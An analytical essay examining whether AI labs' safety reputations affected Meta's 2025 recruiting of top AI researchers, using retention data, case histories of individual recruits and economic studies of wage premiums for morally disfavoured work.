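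Apple wasn't training frontier models, so its handling of catastrophic risks is unlikely to have driven people away, but Ruoming Pang and Mark Lee still left for Meta. Apple's losses had more to do with Apple than with Meta, since its employees also had other options. By the summer of 2026, more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

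Daniel Gross's move to Meta seems at first to be strong evidence against the safety explanation. He was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, which he had co-founded with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy solely to build superintelligence safely. Investors had valued the company at $32 billion. After it refused to sell to Meta, Gross left on 29 June 2025 to lead Meta's AI products division, according to Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025).

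Gross was an investor and executive, though. Safe Superintelligence's technical team reported to Sutskever, and none of MSL's known recruits came from it. Gross may also have been leaving anyway, since Sutskever wrote that his time there had "been winding down", in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar. In his farewell message, Gross praised the company and expected "miracles to follow". Meta offered him more than a salary, as it also took a stake in his venture capital business, CTech reports. His move shows that a co-founder of a company devoted to safety could join Meta, but not that its researchers were willing to do the same.

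The comparison between OpenAI and DeepMind is stronger evidence against the safety explanation. The institute's experts gave them similar grades in both editions of the index, with DeepMind slightly ahead in December 2024 and OpenAI slightly ahead in July 2025. Yet OpenAI is known to have lost 12 people to Meta, while DeepMind lost between two and nine. Something other than safety must explain most of that difference.

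DeepMind's researchers weren't unusually loyal, either. They were willing to leave for a large, wealthy company, but Microsoft recruited more of them than Meta did. Microsoft hired about two dozen DeepMind employees in 2025, according to Jackson.

This leaves Anthropic as the only company whose low losses fit the safety explanation well, and one example isn't enough to separate the effect of its safety reputation from the effects of its other unusual features.

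### Other reasons the losses differed

Anthropic's shares were rising unusually fast. Burleigh puts the company's value at $61.5 billion. By the end of July it was close to raising money at $170 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Shibu (2025) in *'We Don't Negotiate'*. An employee with $10 million in shares at the lower valuation would have had about $28 million at the higher one, ignoring any new shares issued.

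Anthropic's shares kept rising. In August 2026 the company was aiming for a stock market listing at a $2 trillion valuation, Fore reports. At that price, shares worth a little over $3 million at the $61.5 billion valuation would be worth about $100 million. Nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of this in June 2025, but employees who expected the company to grow had a financial reason to turn Meta down, whether or not they believed in Anthropic's mission.

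Rising share value can't be the whole explanation, because the value of OpenAI's shares also roughly tripled between 2023 and the end of 2024. OpenAI's internal turmoil also set it apart from Anthropic, and one source told Hayden Field that the turmoil made OpenAI easier to recruit from than the other labs.

The turmoil at OpenAI was partly about safety. Some of the directors' complaints about Altman concerned it, and a former employee who opposed OpenAI's plan to become for-profit warned that the company's technology could be deadly. Researchers may have lost faith in OpenAI partly because of its safety record. But any who then joined Meta, which had a worse record, are unlikely to have chosen it for safety.

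DeepMind had a more direct way of keeping people. According to Nolan, it reportedly enforced non-compete clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months while it still paid them. A researcher under a 12-month clause who accepted Meta's offer in July 2025 could not have started until July 2026. Any count that stops at the end of 2025 will miss such people and overstate DeepMind's success at keeping researchers.

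The number of people each company lost may also reflect whom Meta approached. Meta had no reasoning model and OpenAI had pioneered them, so Meta had an obvious reason to recruit more heavily there. If it approached 45 people at OpenAI and 12 joined, 27 percent accepted. If it approached only eight at Anthropic and two joined, 25 percent accepted, and Anthropic's staff would have been about as easy to persuade as OpenAI's. Amodei's remark about "plenty of people" suggests that Meta approached more than eight at Anthropic, but he is the only source for it.

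Pobar, one of the two people Anthropic lost, had previously spent eleven years at Meta. Former colleagues are easier to recruit, and most of Anthropic's researchers had never worked at Meta.

Finally, people who care about safety are more likely to join Anthropic. It may have lost few employees because such people are hard to hire away, so its retention doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta would keep more of their own staff by becoming more careful about safety.

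### What happened in 2026

Developers kept competing for researchers in 2026, and DeepMind's position got worse. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers and engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1, according to Zeki's data in Nolan. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him.

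Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Meta drew more of them than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the better safety grade throughout 2025, which suggests that these researchers did not choose mainly on safety. Meta may have drawn more because it made more offers or larger ones.

Five current and former DeepMind staff who explained the departures to Nolan mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Other people pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research and its growing focus on products, but no one in either group named safety.

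Meta is also the second-largest source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, after Google, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Meta is a very large employer, so this isn't strong evidence that its researchers are unhappy.

As Anthropic's value grew, Amodei worried that new recruits were coming for the money instead of the mission, a source told Axios. Candidates have to pass a "culture interview", and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

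It is unclear when Anthropic started asking this question. Two former employees said it was not part of the interview in their time, while posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. The company has held culture interviews since it was founded, according to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic's interview question about worthless shares is a weak test, because candidates who want the money have an incentive to give the answer Anthropic hopes for. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if their shares became worthless, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Fore reports that others spend more than $4,000 on coaching before they apply.

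Amodei worries about people who joined Anthropic after its shares had soared. Most of the employees who refused Meta in 2025 had joined when Anthropic was worth far less, which is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer. But by the time Meta approached them, they too owned shares that were rising quickly, so they had both the mission and the money as reasons to stay.

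## Did Meta pay extra because of its reputation?

Employers usually have to pay more to fill jobs that people would rather not do. According to Futurism, John Herrman of New York Magazine argued that Meta's offers were so large because the technology industry widely dislikes Zuckerberg, and he had to pay researchers to put up with him.

Herrman makes a narrower claim in the one sentence that Futurism quotes. He writes that Zuckerberg had a weaker pitch for the future of AI than Elon Musk, whose chatbot had produced Nazi-themed posts the month before, and that this "goes a long way toward explaining his company’s outlier offers".

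The comparison with Musk weakens the case that Meta paid extra because of its safety record. The Future of Life Institute graded Musk's company, xAI, almost as low as Meta in July 2025. If a weak safety record were enough to raise pay, xAI should have needed to make offers as large as Meta's, but Herrman treats Meta as the exception.

Futurism guesses that people were reluctant because of Llama 4, Zuckerberg's vague vision and Meta's work culture. It doesn't list safety as a reason. Tijmen Blankevoort, a former AI researcher at Meta, had just written that staff feared losing their jobs "on a daily basis".

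Siegler's *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers* describes reported offers growing from $100 million to $1 billion or more while people kept turning them down. But Meta pays only the people who accept. For Herrman to be right, those people must have needed extra money to overcome their own reluctance, or been able to demand more because others were reluctant.

### What a researcher gives up by moving

A researcher has reason to accept an offer if the extra pay is worth more to her than everything she would lose by moving, after counting anything she would gain. The employer's reputation is one item in that sum. Here is an invented researcher who earns $8 million a year:

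| What changes if she moves to Meta | What it is worth to her, per year |
|---|---|
| She forfeits shares in her present company | $10 million |
| She leaves colleagues and a mission she believes in | $5 million |
| She may end up at a company that never catches up | $3 million |
| She dislikes Meta's social media business | $3 million |
| She worries about Meta's safety record | $1 million |
| She gets more computing power | Minus $2 million |
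| **Extra pay she needs** | **$20 million** |

She will move for $28 million a year, or $112 million over four years. Only $1 million a year of that is the compensating differential for safety, the part of her pay that makes up for Meta's safety record. If Meta became the most careful developer in the industry, it could hire her for $27 million a year. Someone who knew only the size of the offer could therefore greatly overestimate what Meta's safety record costs it.

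Another researcher might want the same $20 million, but $15 million of it to make up for her concerns about safety. Her contract would look identical, so the size of Meta's offers doesn't show how much safety mattered. Economists who want to measure such premiums have to study simpler cases.

### What economists have measured

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, some of the earliest careful work in this area, Stern (2004) found that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish their research. Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, because comparing pay across companies can mislead. Companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere.

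Scientists differ a great deal in how much they want the freedom to publish. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some needed none. The most able and best trained wanted more, and so did those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge and not mainly as a way to get a better job.

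The largest body of evidence on pay and company conduct comes from Sweden. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records of the country's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 industries, then compared pay in the top-rated fifth of industries with pay in the rest. Their main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests measure men's cognitive and other skills.

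Men in the greenest industries earned about 8 percent less than similar men in the same occupation elsewhere. Among people who had worked in both kinds of industry, the gap was about 5 percent. Krueger and colleagues also found that, within the same industry, staff at firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4 percent less. They found no sign that greener industries made up for lower pay with shorter hours or faster promotion.

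In a test close to Meta's situation, they found that firms paid more in years when damaging news came out about the firms' environmental, social or governance record. The NZ Herald, reporting on an earlier version of the research, put the increase at about 6.5 percent in the year after a scandal. This fits the idea that a bad reputation raises wages, though a firm in trouble may also pay more because its staff are worried about their jobs.

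In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied pay in jobs that people consider wrong, such as selling tobacco or making weapons. They asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of industries, then matched the ratings to a national wage survey. Industries rated one standard deviation less moral (roughly an industry's typical distance from the average) paid between 7.4 and 14.8 percent more, depending on which industries the study included and who rated them. These figures account for workers' age, experience and responsibilities, but tobacco and weapons companies may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record.

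To isolate the effect of morality, Schneider and colleagues set up a laboratory labour market in which 240 people, in groups of six, competed for jobs from computer-run firms over 15 rounds. The job was to give harmless advice in some markets and, in others, dishonest advice that was likely to cost the recipient money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria.

Pay for the harmless job moved toward 2.90 Swiss francs a round, as theory predicted. Pay for the dishonest job averaged about 2.60 francs more, and the gap grew over time. The participants had earlier played a game in which they could gain by lying. Of those who had told the truth, 21.5 percent never bid for the dishonest job, compared with 4.3 percent of those who had lied. The liars were also hired more often, in about three-quarters of rounds compared with half for the others.

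The premium therefore went disproportionately to the people who minded lying least. Everyone hired in a round received the same wage, so a participant with no objection to lying earned more because others objected. Similarly, a researcher who didn't care about Meta's reputation could have asked for more money because Meta had fewer people to choose from.

Researchers sometimes argue that by joining a company they distrust, they can reduce the harm it does. Schneider and colleagues tested this argument in a second experiment. They kept the number of harmful jobs fixed, so refusing one prevented nothing, and let whoever took the job reduce the harm at a small cost to themselves. Participants who cared only about results should have wanted the harmful job as much as a beneficial one, but the more honest participants still tended to avoid it. If AI researchers are similar, Meta would struggle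 to win over those who distrust it by promising them influence over safety.

A scandal may have hurt Meta's hiring before. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 CNBC report that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data. They call this evidence anecdotal, and the scandal concerned privacy, which would have been a familiar complaint to many of the people Meta approached in 2025.

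Workers can also care about an employer's conduct for selfish reasons. In Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), 434 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small paid tasks, named the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. Those who had first read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents among those who had not, an 11 percent difference that was only marginally significant. The message had the largest effect on workers with perfect ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message removed most of that difference.

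In a second experiment, on a site where freelancers bid for larger jobs, people who learned of the employer's social responsibility bid 44 percent less. Burbano's survey of workers in the first experiment suggests that they saw charitable giving as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. A researcher who asks Meta for extra money because of its reputation may likewise be thinking more about the 2025 layoffs than about people its models might harm.

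### Do these findings apply to people who are already rich?

Nobody has run such a study on people who earn $10 million a year. The simplest assumption is that they want the same percentage increase as everyone else. At the upper Swiss estimate of 14.8 percent, someone earning $10 million would want about $1.5 million more a year to work for a company one standard deviation worse. A package of $100 million over four years would pay $25 million a year. That is a raise of $15 million, about ten times what they would want for working at the worse company.

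The percentage is probably higher for rich people, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Someone who has paid off a mortgage and can afford to retire gives up very little by turning down another million. The investor Deedy Das said that for some researchers, no sum is enough.

There is also some evidence that the best workers care more. The top-rated workers in Burbano's first experiment gave up the most pay, and the most capable scientists in *The Price of Silence* wanted the most extra pay to give up publishing. Krueger and colleagues found that people in greener industries had higher cognitive and other skills. Meta was recruiting from the top of its field, so it may have faced a larger premium than the average for ordinary workers.

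But Meta could also choose people who cared little about its safety record. An employer doesn't have to pay a premium if it can fill its jobs with workers who have no objection, and Meta needed only about 50 people. The researchers it approached also had less reason to feel personally responsible than a participant in a laboratory experiment who has to write a lie, because they would be improving a chatbot, and any catastrophe would be uncertain and perhaps years away.

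### How a few willing people can keep the price down

Industry insiders told Goldman that fewer than 1,000 people in the world were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 and Meta has 50 jobs to fill. Suppose also that 600 of them would join for an extra $5 million a year, 300 would want an extra $50 million, and 100 would refuse at any price.

Meta can fill every post from the first group for $250 million a year. If a scandal made 100 people in that group refuse to work at Meta, the total number of refusers would double, but 500 candidates in that group would remain and Meta would still pay $250 million a year.

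What matters is the **marginal recruit**, the last person Meta must persuade in order to fill its posts. The cost rises only when reluctance spreads far enough to change who that person is:

| Who turns against Meta | Whom Meta can hire | Extra pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody beyond the original 100 | 50 people who want $5 million | $250 million |
| 100 of the 600 | 50 people who want $5 million | $250 million |
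| 570 of the 600 | 30 who want $5 million and 20 who want $50 million | $1.15 billion |
| 570 of the 600, and all 300 who wanted $50 million | 30 who want $5 million, leaving 20 posts empty | $150 million |

In the third row, we assume that Meta negotiates with each person separately. If it had to pay everyone the same, it would have to pay all 50 recruits as much as the 20 expensive ones, for a total of $2.5 billion. In the last row, Meta spends less than at the start because money no longer gets it the people it wants, which would give it a strong reason to change.

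Meta seems to have found nearly as many people as it wanted for its superintelligence team, though some may have been second choices. An unconfirmed list of the team from July 2025 had 44 names, and Zuckerberg reportedly wanted 50.

Far fewer refusals can matter if the people who refuse influence others. If 20 respected researchers in the group of 600 refuse and each persuades 28 others, only 20 cheap candidates remain. Researchers do move in groups. More than 19 OpenAI employees followed Mira Murati to Thinking Machines Lab, according to Goldman, and two colleagues from Apple's AI team followed Ruoming Pang to Meta. A company can exploit this by paying one person a great deal in the hope that others will come for less. Meta may have paid Pang more because he could bring colleagues with him.

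Meta could afford even the expensive version of this example. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Paying 50 people $50 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion, about 3.5 percent of that spending. The original bill of $250 million would be about 0.35 percent.

### Other reasons the offers were so large

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks capital spending explains the pay. Ng (2025) writes in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that a typical software startup spends 70 to 80 percent of its money on salaries, so it has to be careful about them. A company that trains frontier models spends most of its money on chips, and can afford to pay its relatively few researchers extremely well to make sure it uses the chips properly. If one researcher made $70 billion of hardware half a percent more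 productive, the gain would be worth $350 million.

Ng points to Netflix, which expected to spend $18 billion on content in 2025 and routinely pays its 14,000 staff above the market rate. Foxconn, a manufacturer with more than a million workers, can't do the same. He adds that a recruit may bring insight into a competitor's technology. OpenAI's experience with reasoning models would have been especially useful to Meta.

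This explains why Meta was willing to pay so much, but not why researchers could hold out for it, since a company that can afford $100 million would still prefer to pay $10 million. Reluctance to join Meta could have given researchers that bargaining power, but so could competition between employers. If OpenAI would pay $30 million a year to keep somebody who likes both companies equally, Meta has to offer more than $30 million, whatever its reputation.

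OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in a year to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue over the same period, according to a report by The Information cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. After OpenAI lost researchers to Meta, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward the most valued employees.

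OpenAI also raised its pay, even though it has a better safety grade than Meta. This makes it harder to estimate any extra amount Meta paid because of its reputation. Only the difference between the two companies' offers can be a premium for Meta's reputation, and neither company has published those figures.

Competition explains some pay packages better than others. Apple didn't try to match Pang's offer, yet Meta reportedly agreed to pay him more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Meta may have been outbidding other companies, or trying to deter Apple from making a counteroffer.

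Another part of the pay replaced shares that researchers forfeited by changing jobs, particularly those who left OpenAI, where the price of equity had roughly tripled. A researcher who received $10 million in OpenAI equity in May 2023 would have held about $31 million at the end of 2024. If half of it had not yet vested, Meta would have had to spend almost $16 million just to replace the shares she lost.

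Recruits also took a risk by joining a company that was behind. A senior executive at a frontier AI company told Forbes that it had been "a while" since his company was particularly interested in Meta's existing AI staff, Futurism reports. A researcher who spent three years at Meta without producing a good model might find her next job harder to get. This is also a reputation problem, and it fits what Erik Meijer, the former Meta director, said about prestige. But Meta would fix it by building better models, since more safety testing wouldn't help much.

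Most of these explanations apply to a small number of stars, and it isn't clear that Meta paid other recruits unusually well. Das told Goldman that Zuckerberg was offering candidates at least $2 million a year. An AI researcher she asked called this "not outrageous at all" and probably low for people who train language models. Das later said that Zuckerberg was negotiating cash pay of more than $10 million a year with people at the big AI companies, but Ng writes that many people who train models already earned $5 million to $10 million.

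If Meta's reputation had put off the whole field, Meta should have had to pay above the going rate at every level, including in its lowest offers. Meijer said that the big companies watch one another's pay closely and that it is very similar on average, though he also said that Meta used "additional equity", a special bonus meant to ensure that nobody left over pay.

### How much of the premium was for safety?

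In the earlier example, a researcher who earns $10 million a year accepts $25 million a year from Meta. A rough calculation from the Swiss estimates suggests that Meta's reputation explains at most a tenth of the $15 million gap if she considers Meta one standard deviation worse than her current employer, and at most about a fifth if she considers it two standard deviations worse.

Safety would account for only part of that, because the Swiss ratings cover anything people find immoral about an industry. For Meta, that would include its privacy record and Instagram's effects on children. A few recruits may have wanted far more than these percentages suggest, but Meta had little reason to choose them over equally good people who wanted less.

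Herrman is probably right that Meta's image raised its offers. But the complaints were mostly about its leaders, products and treatment of staff, and none of the evidence on pay separates their effect from that of safety concerns. The extra pay needed to offset Meta's safety record could have been zero and was probably small for most recruits, since competition, forfeited shares and the value of good researchers to a company with so much hardware can explain very large offers without it.

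A small premium would still have given Meta some reason to improve. If each of 50 recruits wanted an extra $1 million a year because of Meta's safety record, the company could eventually have saved $50 million a year by removing their doubts. That would pay for a lot of safety testing, but it is less than 0.1 percent of what Meta spent on capital projects in 2025, and far too little to persuade the company to hold back a major model.

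## Did the people Meta hired stay?

Several of the best-known recruits left within 14 months, but none seems to have publicly given safety concerns as a reason. If Meta's pay had brought in researchers who still had doubts about its safety record, some of them would probably have left early and said why.

### The eleven people in the memo

Of the eleven researchers and engineers Zuckerberg named in June 2025, the press has reported the departure of only one, Jiahui Yu.

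| Recruit | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jiahui Yu | Announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company |
| Shengjia Zhao | No reported departure, though he nearly returned to OpenAI in 2025 |
| Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren | No reported departure |
| Trapit Bansal, Joel Pobar, Jack Rae, Johan Schalkwyk, Pei Sun | Unclear |

People can leave quietly, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that somebody stayed.

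Yu announced his departure on 14 August 2026, almost 14 months after he joined. He wrote that he wanted to give all his energy to something he had come to see as crucial to humanity's future and that few people were exploring, according to 智东西's Chinese-language article *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), but he didn't say what it was. It could be a safety project, but founders of all sorts of companies talk this way. At Meta he had worked on models that handle images and video as well as text, and his team had released several of them since April. Colleagues publicly wished him well.

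Meta nearly lost Zhao much sooner. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that he threatened to quit and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Meta responded by making him chief AI scientist. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesperson, replied that Zhao had co-founded the lab and held a leadership role from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had said much the same when he announced the title in July 2025, writing that Meta had decided to "formalize his leadership role". Both accounts could be true, since Zhao may have had a leadership role from the start and still received the title because he threatened to leave.

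Zhao was in a strong position to make demands of Meta at this point, because he had helped create ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. Nobody has reported that he asked for any change in how Meta handled safety.

### The exits of August 2025

Less than two months after Zuckerberg announced MSL, Business Insider reported that at least eight people had left it. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure, and some were new recruits, according to TipRanks. Meta responded that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size".

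Meta had a point, because MSL included nearly all of its AI staff. A Verge article that techyes reposted put the division at thousands of people. If it had 3,000, eight departures would be about 0.3 percent. Reporters surely missed some departures, but the ones they found don't amount to an exodus.

Most of the recruits who had drawn the big offers worked in TBD Lab, the small group inside MSL that builds its next models. Meta said only one active member of that group, Ethan Knight, had left by then. He moved to OpenAI after less than a month. According to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), Avi Verma, whom Meta had expected to join from OpenAI, backed out.

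These two cases are suggestive because both men changed their minds quickly. Something they learned about Meta may have put them off, or OpenAI may have made them a better offer. Neither seems to have explained his decision publicly.

### Ruoming Pang's seven months

Pang, who had left Apple for a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million, ran AI infrastructure at MSL. He left for OpenAI in February 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI had pursued him aggressively for several months, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*.

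Before he left, Pang reportedly told colleagues that he liked working at Meta and had no worries about its infrastructure (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, 2026). People about to resign often say such things, but his departure still looks more like the result of a good offer from OpenAI than a protest against Meta.

He probably gave up a great deal of money. If his $200 million vested in equal quarterly instalments over four years, he would have received two of the 16 instalments, or $25 million, after seven months and lost the other $175 million. His actual contract depended on milestones and may have paid more at the start, so the sum could be very different. OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays him. Whether it replaced most of what he lost or he was willing to leave without it, Meta's vesting schedule did not keep him at the company.

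### Andrew Tulloch refuses, joins and leaves

Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. Jacobs reports in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* that in the summer of 2025 Murati rebuffed Zuckerberg's attempt to discuss buying the lab, and that Zuckerberg also approached its employees.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's offer to Tulloch could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over several years, assuming the largest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down and became the standard example of a researcher who could not be recruited with money.

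In October 2025 he joined Meta after all. His pay is undisclosed, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's later reporting. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he accepted more or less than the offer he had refused.

It isn't clear what changed Tulloch's mind, but it probably wasn't an improvement in Meta's safety record. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D in July 2025, around the time he refused, and another D in December, after he had joined. If he had refused because of Meta's safety record, he would have had little reason to think differently three months later. He could have decided that the money mattered more, or that he could improve the company from inside, but there is no sign that safety was ever his concern.

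On 9 September 2026, about 11 months after he arrived, he told colleagues that he was leaving. He didn't say where he was going. He did not respond to a request for comment, and Meta declined to comment.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, adds that Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and AI assistant, which it announced the day before. The source is one unnamed person briefed on the matter. If the account is right, Tulloch had wanted to leave for a while but stayed to help finish a major release, which he probably wouldn't have done if he thought the release was dangerous.

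### Other people from Thinking Machines Lab

Several of Tulloch's colleagues followed him to Meta. In the spring of 2026 Joshua Gross, who had helped build the lab's main product, joined MSL to lead engineering teams. Business Insider counted him as the fifth founding team member to make the move, according to NDTV Profit. Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang then followed, and that at least seven founding members had gone to Meta by late April.

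Keenable's automated tally of four moves from the lab to Meta is therefore too low. By the spring the lab had about 130 employees, more than four times as many as at its launch, so it started with about 32 at most. If the founding team was everyone who worked there at launch, Meta had hired more than a fifth of it.

At least three of these people, Tulloch, Gross and Jen, had worked at Meta before. They knew more than most outsiders about how Meta operated, and they went back anyway. But Meta had become a frontier developer since Gross left in 2022 and Tulloch in 2023, so their earlier jobs may have taught them little about how it now tested its models.

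Tulloch's refusal was clearly only a delay. It's harder to say this of the others, because no press account establishes that Meta made them firm offers in 2025. Meta said at the time that it had made offers to only a handful of people at the lab. Some of those who moved in 2026 may not have heard from Meta before then.

The same goes for Luke Metz, another co-founder of the lab, who joined Meta in August 2026 after a second spell at OpenAI. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) doesn't mention an earlier offer from Meta.

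People also left Meta for the lab. Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, became its chief technology officer. The accounts of the lab's staff refusing Meta reflect their views in July 2025, when their company was new and its prospects looked excellent. By the following summer, several of its founders had left for competitors.

### Was turnover at Meta unusual?

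Senior researchers changed jobs often in 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three other senior researchers to found a startup. Barret Zoph, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left OpenAI for Google the same month. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Axios reported that she then rejoined OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

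Axios also gives reasons for moving that have nothing to do with any one employer. Some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others feared that AI would soon automate part of their work, and wanted to use their bargaining power while they still had it. Researchers also told Axios they cared about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and the freedom to choose their technical approach.

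These individual cases don't give a departure rate for each company, but SignalFire's older retention rates allow a rough comparison. Of eleven people, one or two would be expected to leave within 15 months at Anthropic's rate, and two or three at Meta's company-wide rate. Yu is the only member of the memo group reported to have left. If two of the five people whose position is unclear have also left, the total of three would be ordinary for Meta. If all five have left, the total of six would be more than twice what SignalFire's rates imply.

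The group of famous recruits looks less stable if it includes Pang and Tulloch, who were not in the memo. But both were already famous for their pay, so reporters were bound to cover their departures. Equally well-paid recruits who stay don't make headlines, so a list of prominent departures makes turnover look worse than it is.

Meta should also have expected to lose these researchers at a higher rate than its other staff. It had selected people who would leave a good job for a better offer, and its competitors could make offers too. Lucas Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues, for example, had been at OpenAI for about six months when they left for Meta. High turnover among such researchers would be weak evidence that Meta had disappointed them.

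### What people said when they left

The table covers people whom Meta recruited in 2025 and who then left or backed out.

| Person | Time at Meta | Next employer | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma | Never started | OpenAI | None reported |
| Ethan Knight | Less than a month | OpenAI | None reported |
| Ruoming Pang | Seven months | OpenAI | None reported |
| Mat Velloso, who led product development for MSL's developer platforms | About seven months | Not reported | None reported |
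| Andrew Tulloch | About 11 months | Not announced | None |
| Jiahui Yu | Almost 14 months | His own startup | A neglected problem crucial to humanity's future |

None of these people is on record as objecting to Meta's safety practice, and their destinations are weak evidence of why they left. OpenAI had a better safety grade than Meta in 2025, so a move there could reflect a concern about safety. But OpenAI was also a natural choice for anyone who wanted to work on leading models or own shares in a fast-growing company.

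The sharpest public criticism came from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, who was not one of the recruits. He left at the end of 2025 and criticised Wang's lack of experience in AI research, Observer reports. His complaint was about competence, like those of the unnamed staff at Thinking Machines Lab the summer before.

A researcher at Anthropic resigned over safety in the same week that Tulloch announced his departure. 凤凰网科技 reports that the researcher feared Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build a technology that people might eventually be unable to control. So a frontier researcher could leave over safety and say so, even at the company with the best safety grade. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so it may see more resignations of this kind, and Meta may have had few such people to lose.

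Meta also parted ways with Virtue AI, an AI security company, at the start of October 2026, and a spokesperson said only that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

### How contracts affect when people leave and what they say

Vesting can delay a researcher's departure after she has decided to leave. In the invented contract from earlier, a quarter of the $80 million of shares vests at the end of each year. A researcher who concludes after nine months that Meta is careless about safety would lose $20 million of shares by resigning at once, but would receive them if she waited three months, provided that she and the company met their targets.

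Most people would wait. If she did, her departure would look like a financial decision, and nobody would connect it with whatever had alarmed her. Signing bonuses can have a similar effect, since employers often require people who leave within the first year to repay the bonus.

Yu announced his departure about six weeks after his first anniversary, and Tulloch about a month before his. Both dates are consistent with a large batch of shares vesting after one year, particularly if Tulloch's last day fell in October, but also with the two men finishing their projects. Nobody has published the terms of either contract.

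Contracts can also restrict what people say. A **non-disclosure agreement** bars a former employee from revealing confidential information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A **non-disparagement agreement** bars her from criticising the company, even if everything she says is already public. Companies often offer departing employees money to sign one. OpenAI got bad press in 2024 over its non-disparagement agreements.

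It isn't known whether MSL's contracts contain such terms. LeCun's criticism of Wang suggests that Meta doesn't silence everyone who leaves, but a scientist as prominent as LeCun could have negotiated better terms than most, or ignored the terms he had.

Even without a contract, a departing researcher has reasons to be polite. Yu, for example, will need investors and may want to hire former colleagues. These pressures would discourage complaints about Meta's managers as well as about safety, so they can't explain why most complaints that reached the press were about management, products and working conditions.

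Unvested shares may do more to keep people at Meta than anything they signed. If Meta's grants vest over the usual four years, recruits hired in June 2025 will not own all their shares until mid-2029, and any who doubt the company's safety practices may wait until then to leave.

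## Did competition for researchers change Meta's safety practice?

On paper, Meta was more careful about the risks of its models in 2026 than in 2025. It rewrote its safety framework, published safety reports on its new models and got a slightly better grade. But there is little sign that it made these changes to attract or keep researchers, and new laws and more capable models explain most of them better.

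### What Meta changed

Meta published the new framework on 8 April 2026, together with Muse Spark, the first model from MSL. By October, Meta had released several more Muse models.

| | Before MSL | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the framework | Hacking, fraud, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What happens at the critical level | Meta stops development | Meta continues only if it judges its safeguards sufficient |
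| Who decides | Senior managers | The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk |
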